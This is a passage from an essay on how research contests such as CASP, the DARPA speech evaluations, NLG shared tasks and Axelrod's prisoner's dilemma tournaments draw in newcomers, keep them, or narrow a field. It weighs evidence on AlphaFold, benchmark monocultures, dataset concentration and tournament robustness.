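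The other groups had also improved. In 2020 the automatic servers, which did not include AlphaFold2, were about as good as the best entrants of 2018. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* found that the second-best method of 2020 beat the best of 2018, and credits community benchmarking for the improvement. DeepMind's success in 2018 may also have shown rivals what to try, but they could learn from it partly because CASP publishes its results.

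### Did the newcomers stay?

The number of groups rose from 97 in 2020 to 110 in 2024, but these counts don't show whether any of the same groups returned. There is good evidence that some computer scientists stayed. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* places MULTICOM, which came third in 2018, among the top performers of 2024.

DeepMind is a less straightforward case. In the summer of 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that the company had dissolved the team, and that many of its members had moved on more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had picked the problem because it offered a clean way to show itself and others whether it had succeeded. The company had met that aim before it dissolved the team.

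Even so, machine learning passes the three-part test for recruitment: its practitioners entered, some of them stayed, and most groups in 2024 built their methods around some version of AlphaFold. At least one newcomer, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board.

### What brought people back

A regular timetable helps because, as Richard and colleagues point out, people expect a recurring contest and set aside time for it. A group that does badly at CASP also knows it will have another chance in two years. CASP's main task stayed recognisable for decades, so a group could reuse most of its software even though each round used new proteins. The lensing contests changed so much between rounds that entrants had to redo far more of their work.

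Publication also helps keep newcomers. CASP requires every entrant to describe their method in an abstract, and those who don't can't give a conference talk or be recognised by the assessors. The organisers invite talks from the groups with the most accurate predictions and from those with the most interesting methods. A newcomer with a good idea and a poor score therefore has some chance of getting attention for the idea. In GREAT08, Antony Lewis got that attention only because the organisers created a special prize.

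Returning groups could also start from the previous winner's work. After DeepMind released AlphaFold2, entrants used it to predict complexes, which are structures made of several protein chains. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports high-quality models for about 40% of targets in 2022, up from 8% in 2020, and attributes the gain to wide use of DeepMind's software.

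These features all arrived together, so we can't tell from CASP's record which mattered most. The field was also growing more useful to biologists and drug companies, which would have kept some people working on it without a contest. Still, the contrast with speech recognition suggests that continuing a contest may help keep newcomers. Most of the prolific speech newcomers stopped publishing at the language conferences after the government evaluations ended, while CASP has continued.

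The US National Institutes of Health awarded $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year, according to its record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. If the award was similar in other years, a two-year round cost about $1.3 million, somewhat more than the Netflix Prize. That excludes the work of the assessors and of the laboratories that provide the structures. In 2024, 56 laboratory groups supplied 101 targets.

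### The contest or the data?

AlphaFold2 depended on data that CASP did not produce. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had determined. To predict a protein's structure, it also compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve.

One of the 2020 targets illustrates how much these sequences matter. CASP had divided a very long enzyme into sections, and DeepMind at first found few sequences related to one of them. Its prediction for that section scored 44.0. DeepMind then searched with the sequence of the whole enzyme and found many more relatives, and its new prediction for the section scored 89.0. AlphaFold2 needed roughly 30 related sequences for a good prediction, and a program as good as AlphaFold2 would have had fewer to work with in 1994.

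Like proteins, RNA, a molecule related to DNA, folds into complicated shapes. A separate series of contests, RNA-Puzzles, tested predictions of these shapes before CASP added an RNA category in 2022. In 2024 deep learning was still no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and nearly all predictions were poor when entrants had no related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the main reason is a shortage of data. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA structures may also be harder to predict, but the slow progress suggests that repeated blind contests are not enough without data.

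Data can't be the whole explanation either, because the main databases were open to every entrant in 2020 and AlphaFold2 was still far ahead. DeepMind's design, staff and computing power could all have contributed, but the scores don't show how much each one did.

The contest did improve the system directly in at least one case. When DeepMind tried to predict the whole enzyme, which has 2,180 amino acids, parts of the predicted structure collapsed. Its researchers first worked around the problem by hand. They then found that training the network on longer pieces of protein fixed it, and they used the improved version for later targets. CASP may have had a larger effect by persuading DeepMind to work on proteins at all, as Moult's account implies. Without the contest, a company that wanted a clear test of its methods might have chosen a different problem.

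### Three complaints about CASP

Some critics object that predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds. GDT_TS scores only the amino acids' final positions, so a program could score 100 without revealing how or why the protein reaches that shape. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) describes AlphaFold as raising deep questions about why we do science.

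CASP set out to test predictions of protein structure, and such predictions have been useful, for example in work towards a malaria vaccine. But people sometimes describe the result as a solution to "protein folding" and wrongly assume that it also explains how proteins fold. Results from an alignment benchmark could be misread in the same way. A program might predict which reply to the worried parent most people would prefer without giving any reason why that reply is better.

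The objection also affects who takes part. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved, on average, the models they were given, and none came near AlphaFold2's accuracy. The organisers concluded that they had probably been wrong to think physics was essential, and they dropped refinement from the next round. But in 2024 the best group on RNA combined a physics-based method with deep learning. So did the best group on complexes of antibodies with their targets, although three of its eight predictions were still poor. The organisers' judgement about refinement may have been right for single proteins but wrong for harder problems.

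A second complaint is that careers came to depend on rank, in a field where specialists need CASP for recognition. That pressure helps explain why people return, so high retention only partly reflects enthusiasm. It could also discourage a group from trying an unusual method that might lower its rank. The talks for interesting methods reduce this risk, but it is unclear how much funders consider anything besides the ranking.

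Academic groups also found it hard to compete with a large company after 2020. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* reports that the number of human groups in CAPRI, a sister contest on complexes, fell from 45 before AlphaFold2 to 32 afterwards, while the number of automatic servers stayed at nine. Some groups may have given up because of AlphaFold2, but the figures don't include their reasons.

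At CASP itself, academic groups recovered by building on DeepMind's software. In 2024 the best entrant on single proteins did slightly better than AlphaFold3, the newest version of that software. AlphaFold3 still beat every entrant at predicting how small molecules, such as drugs, attach to proteins. To help groups with little computing power, a team called MassiveFold gave entrants about 8,000 ready-made models for each of many targets. This didn't generally raise the best scores, but it helped some weaker groups improve.

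### Retiring solved problems

A contest has little left to measure once its problem is largely solved, so CASP's organisers have changed the tasks.

| Round | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Dropped refinement and the prediction of which amino acids touch | AlphaFold2 had made both much less useful for single proteins |
| 2022 | Added trials of RNA, small molecules attached to proteins, and molecules with several shapes | To find out whether deep learning would work there too |
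| 2024 | Withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex at first | Researchers often don't know it in practice |
| 2026 | Gave complexes from the immune system their own category | Deep learning often fails on them |

The 2026 call for targets includes a rule of thumb that a structure probably isn't hard enough for CASP if AlphaFold3 can produce a good model of it. The organisers admit that this narrower focus makes suitable targets harder to find. It also requires them to know which structures are hard to predict. They list proteins embedded in cell membranes among the weak points of current methods, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found that predictions for these proteins were as accurate as for others. That finding rested on only 15 cases over three rounds, so more tests seem reasonable.

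Replacing tasks this way gives experienced groups a reason to return, but it also makes it harder for beginners to compete. Someone who entered in 1994 could start with a single protein, on which nobody did very well, while a beginner in 2026 has to learn DeepMind's tools and then improve on them.

### The 2026 round

More than 100 research centres submitted predictions to the seventeenth round. It covered immune complexes, small molecules attached to proteins, RNA and DNA, molecules that take several shapes, and unusually difficult proteins. Entrants also had to estimate how accurate their models were. The organisers wanted to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning had yet to succeed, because the 2024 results had suggested that progress was levelling off.

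The NIH record gives 31 May 2025 as the end of its grant period. The contest went ahead, and its website still names the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences as a sponsor, without giving an amount. A weakness of using repeated rounds to keep newcomers is that someone has to find the money again every few years, even after the most famous problem has been solved.

The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news agency report, Mao and Yang (2026) say that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team combined several prediction programs and ran them on one of the world's most powerful computers. So a university group can still win, at least with a national supercomputing centre as its partner. The report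 is based on information from that centre and gives ranks rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether anyone has solved the problem of predicting immune complexes.

General-purpose AI models may be the next newcomers. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) reports that these models have beaten the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds on the same task, but argues that they do it by remembering biological data from their training. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases and much worse when they couldn't. The structures from early rounds have been public for decades, so testing models on them is a poor way to tell prediction from memory. CASP can test the same models on proteins whose structures nobody has published.

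## How a benchmark narrows a field or pushes a discipline out

By 2024, most groups at CASP were building on some version of AlphaFold. This made sense, because it was the best method available, but it left fewer people working on anything else. A field can narrow like this without anyone intending it, in four steps:

1. Newcomers compete without sharing the incumbents' theory. An engineer with a low word error rate can beat a linguist without knowing any phonetics.
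2. Work that doesn't raise the score loses standing. A linguist may correctly explain why speakers drop certain sounds, but reviewers start asking how much the explanation lowers the error rate.
3. Researchers who want a safe career start from the current best method. A small change to last year's winner will probably give them something to publish.
4. Alternatives fade. Fewer students learn them and fewer people maintain their software, so their scores fall further behind.

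A new method can struggle to catch up with an established one, even if it would be better in the long run. In *Position*, a paper on what AI research may have lost because of benchmarks, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that an established method already has software, agreed ways of testing it and years of tuning. Anyone with a new method has to rebuild much of this before they can compete. In machine translation, for example, researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until computers, data and training techniques improved.

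### How linguists lost influence

John Makhoul, whose team at BBN entered a hidden Markov model in DARPA's speech contests in 1987, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who cared about theory used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". That objection was serious while researchers judged one another's work by argument, but it carried much less weight once a team could answer it with a lower error rate.

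*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 NLP researchers about how their field had changed. The older ones remembered a small community where everyone knew one another and a demonstration succeeded if it showed something no machine had done before. Many recalled the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One traced the climb in scores to the Penn Treebank, a 1993 collection of sentences marked up with their grammatical structure. Another said DARPA began demanding yearly measurements after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001.

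By the time of the interviews, some researchers felt that a typical paper had to improve a score by a couple of percent, and that anyone who tried something different could expect bad reviews. One described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. That account is second-hand, and a study of people who stayed can't show how many left or why. But the account fits with the fall in linguistics' share of NLP's citations and with Church's memory of his own field.

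The linguists' rule-based speech recognition programs had also performed badly. Koch and Peterson call their results anaemic, so linguists deserved to lose some of their influence over transcription. But word error rate measured only transcription, so it provided no evidence about the value of linguists' work on other questions, such as how context changes what a sentence means.

### Koch and Peterson's history of AI

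Koch and Peterson argue that something similar later happened to AI research as a whole. They distinguish two ways of judging scientific work. In "organic" evaluation, researchers decide over several years which ideas to adopt, through peer review, citation and their own attempts to use them. Researchers weigh many qualities, including novelty, simplicity, cost and how much an idea explains. In "formal" evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few measures in advance and everyone gets a quick, clear result. Most sciences use both. A microbiologist's theory of how a bacterium behaves goes through organic evaluation, while a drug based on it must pass a clinical trial. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research came to depend mostly on formal evaluation.

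The change was gradual. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers cared most about accuracy but still published learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has trained on. A program that learned well from a few examples looked good on such a chart. Most papers later replaced these charts with tables that listed only accuracy. Several kinds of method remained competitive throughout this period, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, and each was popular for some years.

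In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989. But its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them use eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and 10,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers concluded that they could raise scores simply by using bigger networks and more data.

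Koch and Peterson measured what followed by searching 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five approaches. They estimated the rate at which papers on each approach appeared. The rate for deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the others stayed roughly level. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop.

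Koch and Peterson write that approaches other than neural networks "effectively faded away", which is true of those approaches' share of the field but not of the number of papers on them. If researchers publish 100 papers a year on Bayesian models while the field grows from 1,000 to 5,000 papers a year, the share falls from 10% to 2% even though the output is unchanged. Counting all neural networks as one approach also hides variety among them. Koch and Peterson say there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, but this seems too strong, since Lotfi and colleagues describe how researchers in 2020 adapted a network for analysing medical images to generate pictures in a new way.

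A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Large networks are also hard to understand, so reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores. This account explains why the narrowing sped up when it did, which makes it more convincing than the claim that benchmarks produced the monoculture by themselves.

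### Concentration on a few datasets

A field can also narrow when its researchers test everything on the same data. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied this using Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded which datasets each paper used. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and image generation.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 as they all crowd onto one. For *n* datasets it equals

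*G* = (sum of the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice) / (2*n* × total uses)

Suppose that a task has four datasets and 100 recorded uses, 70 of one dataset and 10 of each of the others. Three pairs differ by 60 and the rest don't differ, so the sum is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360:

*G* = 360 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.45

The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so Koch and colleagues multiply by *n*/(*n* − 1). Here the corrected value is 0.45 × 4/3 = 0.60, which was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In this example, a rise of that size would increase the leading dataset's share of uses from about 62% to 70%.

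Twelve institutions also had a lot of influence over what everyone measured, because they had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their programs on data created for image generation.

Some concentration is useful because people can't compare methods without common data. The website also covered recent papers better than older ones. Concentrating on a few datasets is different from concentrating on one method. Dataset concentration grew more slowly in NLP than elsewhere, even though deep learning was taking over the field in those years.

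Raji and colleagues worry most about popular datasets that researchers treat as tests of general ability. One of their main examples is GLUE, a set of tasks for measuring "general language understanding". Its makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing. The final set did not test pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. An expert in pragmatics could therefore do little to raise a model's score, even though the benchmark's name suggested that it covered all of language understanding.

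The Netflix Prize was also narrow, but it was plainly about film ratings. If researchers believe a benchmark covers a whole subject, they have less reason to look at what it omits. Raji and colleagues don't measure how much work GLUE or ImageNet diverted, but they give an older example of the risk. In the 1960s, AI researchers who adopted chess as their test concentrated on searching through long sequences of moves and neglected other problems and approaches. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, along with other methods such as studying a program's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

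### The case for benchmarks

AI research was not particularly open to new ideas before benchmarks. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of its founders, disagreed about whether intelligence rested on logic, and McCarthy left to set up a rival group at Stanford. He later admitted that the leading researchers had "separate empires" and talked to one another too little. DARPA gave a few of them millions of dollars with little oversight. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers seemed. A newcomer with a better program but no famous supervisor would have had little chance.

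Benchmarks gave researchers a way to settle some of these disputes, and they let unfashionable methods win. Linguists had looked down on hidden Markov models before 1987. Most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks by the early 2000s, but neural networks won the 2012 contest that began the supposed monoculture. In interviews with Gururaja and colleagues, one researcher said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and others thought it had helped the field abandon elegant techniques that didn't work well.

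Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, makes the fullest defence of benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage narrow research, but argues that they worked anyway because they are much better at ranking programs than at measuring how good any one of them is. The order of the programs usually stays the same on a new dataset, even though their accuracy often changes. As a severe test, researchers built ImageNot from messy web data, making it as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same.

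This is strong evidence that the ImageNet contests picked designs that were better at recognising images in general, not just those in one set of photographs. It doesn't show that recognising images was the right thing to work on, or rule out that a neglected approach would have done better with the same effort. Hardt also thinks that rankings have become less reliable for language models. Developers train these models on so much of the internet that some may have been trained on material similar to the test, and on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order of the leading ones.

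A contest can quickly promote a method that already wins, but it offers little to one that needs another ten years of work. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks helped AI advance, but argue that they "harvested more than" they "planted". Neural networks could win in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them while other methods scored better. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed the neglect of neural networks before 2011 on funders' demand for immediate results.

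But researchers had also neglected neural networks when benchmarks weren't involved. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book attacking an early form of them, and work on them largely stopped until the 1980s. Organic evaluation can therefore also suppress a good idea for a long time. Lotfi and colleagues admit that all their examples eventually succeeded and that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost for good, so it is hard to tell whether benchmarks have suppressed more good ideas than they have rescued.

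### Benchmarks or computing power?

Computing power may explain the narrowing after 2012 better than benchmarks do. Benchmarks had been spreading for 25 years by then, and several kinds of method had flourished alongside them. Then researchers gained graphics cards and huge datasets, which neural networks could use far better than other methods. Money also moved towards companies that had plenty of both. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent just over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

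These companies had reasons to prefer bigger networks even without a leaderboard. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest option because it guaranteed at least some improvement. Common software also steered researchers toward similar methods. Researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that as more people used the same programming tools, they also chose methods that were easy to build with those tools. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that AI tools increase scientists' individual output but narrow the range of themes they study collectively. Benchmarks are unlikely to be the main cause of that narrowing, because most sciences aren't organized around them.

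Benchmarks still affected how much an advantage in computing power mattered. Large networks needed more electricity and data than competing methods and were harder to explain. If reviewers had given these drawbacks as much weight as accuracy, bigger networks would have looked less impressive. Lotfi and colleagues similarly argue that industry, computing costs and the real success of some methods all contributed, and that benchmarks probably amplified their effects.

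The linguists' case is different because they began losing influence more than 20 years before AlexNet. Faster computers contributed then too, since hidden Markov models needed more processing and more recordings than earlier researchers had. But the programs of the time were tiny by later standards, and the contests directly changed what counted as good work. Benchmarks therefore seem to explain the displacement of linguists better than they explain the decline of support vector machines. The linguists' experience is also more relevant to sociologists or philosophers considering joining an alignment benchmark, because they too could find that their best work doesn't affect the score.

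### A field that hesitated

Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), who build programs that write text such as weather reports based on measurements, had a chance to consider these risks in advance. By 2006 shared tasks were common in machine translation, summarisation and other areas of language processing, but not in NLG. That year Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz proposed one for NLG.

Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition?*, replied with eight reasons for caution. One was that nobody had offered to pay for the contest, whereas the US government had spent millions of dollars on earlier ones. Another was that NLG programs did very different jobs, such as drafting letters and answering questions in conversation, so comparing them made little sense. Many different texts could also be equally good, so there was no single correct answer to score against.

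They also distrusted the available metrics. Machine translation researchers had for years reported progress using BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a program's text shares with a human translation. By 2006 several papers had shown that BLEU scores could differ from people's judgements of quality. In the same year, Belz and Reiter, in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, found that one metric matched human judgements well, with a correlation above 0.8, but that all the metrics they tested were biased towards programs that chose the most common wording. A contest scored this way could have put programs built on linguistic knowledge at a disadvantage even when people preferred their texts.

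Scott and Moore's most serious fear was that a shared task would stifle new ideas. All the entrants would need the same input, and choosing it would settle questions that researchers still disagreed about. In a contest for programs that write stock market reports, for example, the organisers could supply raw prices, and each program would have to select which movements to mention. If they instead supplied a list of important events, they would already have made that selection, and nobody could use the contest to test a theory of how to make it. Scott and Moore cited a DARPA programme in which nine spoken dialogue systems performed the same task at great expense. They wrote that many people thought researchers had learned almost nothing from it about building better systems.

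Researchers debated the proposal at a two-day workshop in April 2007. Reiter thought they should try a shared task and see what happened. Mellish and Scott argued in *NLG Evaluation* that the most useful shared tasks might not be the easiest to run. The first contests covered the small, well-defined problem of referring to an object so that a reader can pick it out from others. Slides from the University of Edinburgh date this series to 2007–2009 and describe a later contest in which programs guided people through a virtual world. In *Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Viethen and Dale thought it was unclear what the field would gain even from a shared task on referring to objects.

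Nearly 20 years later, Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, reviewed what had happened, using the papers at the field's main conference.

| Year | Papers | How researchers evaluated their work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 25 | Arguments from linguistics or engineering; no quantitative tests of a hypothesis |
| 2000 | 38 | A wide mixture, including human ratings, metrics and tests with users |
| 2010 | 37 | Many shared task entries, with standard metrics and human ratings |
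| 2020 | 46 | Standard methods, plus much research on evaluation itself |

Some of the sceptics' fears did not come true. According to Reiter, NLG researchers insisted on human evaluation in 2010, when it had become unusual at the main NLP conferences. They also studied evaluation itself, and both of the conference's best papers in 2020 were about it. The debate may have encouraged this, since Scott and Moore had urged colleagues to learn to run better studies with people. But Reiter had proposed the original contest, so he isn't a neutral judge of how it turned out.

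*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reported that most evaluation in natural language generation (NLG) relied on automatic metrics, which only weakly reflected human judgements. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) found that few researchers adopted better evaluation methods, even though the flaws of the old ones were well known. NLG had close ties to linguistics in 1990 but is now much closer to machine learning.

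The shared tasks were not the only cause of this. The table shows that researchers had started to use quantitative tests before 2006, and the rest of NLP also moved towards machine learning. Nor had avoiding shared tasks brought NLG success. Scott and Moore themselves admitted that the field had made little impact, judging by its publications, products and funding. The episode suggests that a field can accept shared tasks without immediately giving up its own standards, but that keeping those standards takes continued effort.

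### Early signs that an organiser can check

Organisers can look for narrowing after each round, while they can still change the rules.

- **Starting points.** Ask entrants which earlier system they built on. A rush towards the last winner is normal. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a recurring cycle in which researchers first apply a new method to everything and then look for its faults and for alternatives. It is more worrying if most teams still start from the same system several rounds later, when scores have stopped rising.
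- **Subjects.** Check whether the entrants' papers increasingly discuss the same things. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) does this for research papers by picking out each one's most distinctive keywords, counting how often each keyword appears in a year, and calculating the Gini coefficient of the counts.
- **Datasets.** Calculate the same coefficient for the datasets that researchers on the problem use, but also report how many datasets there are. *LAND* (2026), a study of data for sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system, gives a coefficient of zero up to 2015. The reason is that only one public dataset existed, so the measure showed perfect equality when the choice could not have been narrower.
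- **Departures.** Record how many members of the incumbent discipline enter each round, and ask those who stop coming why they left.
- **Reasons for rejection.** Read a sample of the reviews of papers about the problem. Count how many object mainly that the work doesn't improve the score.

Small contests will give erratic figures. Koch and colleagues left out any task with fewer than ten papers in a year. An organiser with eight teams would do better to read all their papers than to calculate a coefficient. Complaints in reviews may be the most useful warning, because they can appear before anyone has left. If they become more common, the organisers can add a judged track for the work reviewers are rejecting.

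## Contests that drew in social scientists

Linguists lost much of their influence over speech recognition because of a score they had not chosen. By contrast, researchers who study human and animal behaviour have run some contests themselves, on questions from their own fields. Entrants in four of the best known submitted, respectively, strategies for a game, rules for learning, predictions about families, and short exercises meant to reduce political hostility.

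### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know when someone should cooperate with a person they will keep meeting. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he describes inviting game theorists to write programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

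| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | You get 0, they get 5 |
| **You defect** | You get 5, they get 0 | 1 point each |

On any single move, a player scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game changes the problem because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

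In the first round, each of the 14 entries played the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each game lasted 200 moves, so two players who always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two who always defected would earn 200 each. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, won with Tit for Tat, which averaged 504.5 points. The program, the shortest entered, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

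Tit for Tat can never score more than its opponent in a game. An entry called JOSS played the same way, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. In one game between them, two of these unprovoked defections set off chains of retaliation, and both programs defected on every move after the 25th. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but both scored very poorly. Eight entries, including Tit for Tat, were "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps at the very end of a game. Against those eight, Tit for Tat averaged 599 points and JOSS 262.

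Axelrod sent his analysis of these results to everyone who wanted to enter a second round, and advertised the round in magazines for owners of small computers. He also made the length of the games unpredictable, so that no program could be written to defect on the last move. He received 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again, and it won again. Axelrod credits its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy for other programs to understand.

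### Who entered Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod lists the discipline of each entrant who held a faculty post.

| Discipline | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 4 | 4 |
| Economics | 4 | 2 |
| Political science | 1 | 1 |
| Sociology | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 |
| Biology, physics and computer science | 0 | 3 |
| **All entries** | **14** | **62** |

The first round was unusually successful at involving social scientists, who had a part in ten of the 14 entries. But Axelrod had invited them, and they already worked on games of this kind. When he opened the contest to everyone, the number of social scientists fell to eight, and only one of them, the psychologist Robyn Dawes, was new. Almost all the growth came from computer hobbyists. Some of them may have been social science students, since the list of entrants gives no discipline for people without a faculty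 post.

Seven of the ten social scientists returned for the second round, which is good retention, although the rounds were close together and Axelrod had invited the earlier entrants back. He found that professors did not do significantly better than the other entrants, including the hobbyists, and neither of the two runners-up to Rapoport was listed as holding a faculty post.

### How far the result depended on the entries

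Axelrod himself gives some of the best evidence that a program's rank depended on its opponents. He had sent first-round entrants a sample program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It would have won that round if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second round, where it came 24th. Some of the new programs tested their opponents with an occasional defection and kept exploiting those that didn't retaliate.

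Axelrod checked whether Tit for Tat's win was just as fragile. He found five programs whose results together predicted almost all of the second-round scores. He then recalculated the contest six times, each time giving five times the weight to one of these programs or to the part of the scores they could not explain. Tit for Tat won five times and came second once. This is a fair test of changes in the mix of entries, but every version still used the programs people had submitted to that round.

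Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving second-round programs running on modern computers and repeated the whole contest 25,000 times, because some programs made random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won about 31%. Axelrod had run the contest only once, so with different luck Borufsen's program might have become famous instead. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, usually came about 12th. Knight and colleagues corrected an error in its surviving code, but nobody knows whether that error had affected the original result.

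They then added 209 newer strategies, making this one of the largest contests of its kind so far. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had been developed by machine learning rather than written by hand. A separate test with only the original entries gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong. Borufsen's program came tenth and again beat Tit for Tat, which tends to get into a long exchange of punishments after an accidental defection.

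The second-round programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had read about Tit for Tat's first win and designed programs to cooperate with it. The published report therefore helped create a field that suited the previous winner. Organisers of any repeated contest face this problem if entrants compete directly against one another. A speech recogniser's error rate, by contrast, doesn't depend on what other teams submit.

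The rules for choosing a winner also mattered. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman used the first-round scores to simulate a contest with group stages and a final. They tried all 756,756 ways of dividing the programs into three groups of five. Tit for Tat won 11% of these contests, the original runner-up won 30%, and the program Rapoport had entered in the first round with William Stein won 25%.

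Those two programs did so well partly because they were written for a game of known length. Each got 600 points against Tit for Tat and left it with 595, the scores that result when a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects twice. Five points hardly mattered in a contest among 15 programs, but they could decide a final among three. The second round's unpredictable ending removed this advantage, so the criticism applies mainly to the first round. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of games won, which put Tit for Tat last. That ranking seems less important, because in a game where both sides can do well, someone trying to earn as many points as possible has no reason to care about beating each opponent.

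### The "tit-for-tat bubble"

The game theorist Ken Binmore makes a broader complaint in his review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*. In his view, Axelrod's contest led popular writers to treat one strategy as the model for human cooperation, which he calls the tit-for-tat bubble. He writes that theorists had already proved in the early 1950s that cooperation can be stable when a game is repeated indefinitely. The same proof covers a great many other stable outcomes.

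Much of the argument is about a simulation that Axelrod ran after the second round. He let programs that scored well become more common in each generation, and Tit for Tat became the most common. Binmore reports that when another researcher, Linster, repeated the simulation, Tit for Tat made up only just over a sixth of the final population. When Linster varied the starting mixture, Tit for Tat finished as the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time.

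Linster also replaced the submitted programs with the 26 simplest possible ones. In many of those runs, more than half of the final population used GRIM, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. The economist James Friedman had entered this strategy in Axelrod's contest, and it came 52nd in the second round. GRIM's very different results against the two sets of programs are a strong reason not to draw general lessons from one set of entries.

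Binmore's criticism of Tit for Tat is persuasive, but he credits Axelrod with getting game theorists to ask which of the many stable outcomes evolution would select, which he says is now their standard approach. So an outsider's contest changed what game theorists worked on, even though they rejected his main conclusion.

Axelrod's work also reached biology through a paper on the evolution of cooperation that he wrote with the biologist William Hamilton. The paper won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The contest format has also lasted. The software that Knight and colleagues used contains more than 200 strategies, and its maintainers update the results whenever someone contributes a new one.

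### The Social Learning Strategies Tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues borrowed Axelrod's format for *Why Copy Others?* (2010), a study of when copying other people is worthwhile. Copying saves the effort of trial and error, but the copied information may be wrong or out of date. Most theories therefore predicted that the best strategy would mix copying with independent learning. The group thought that researchers had tested too few strategies to be sure, so they offered €10,000 for the best one.

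Each simulated individual could learn up to 100 behaviours, which had different payoffs that changed over time. In every round it made one of three moves:

- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random, along with its exact payoff.
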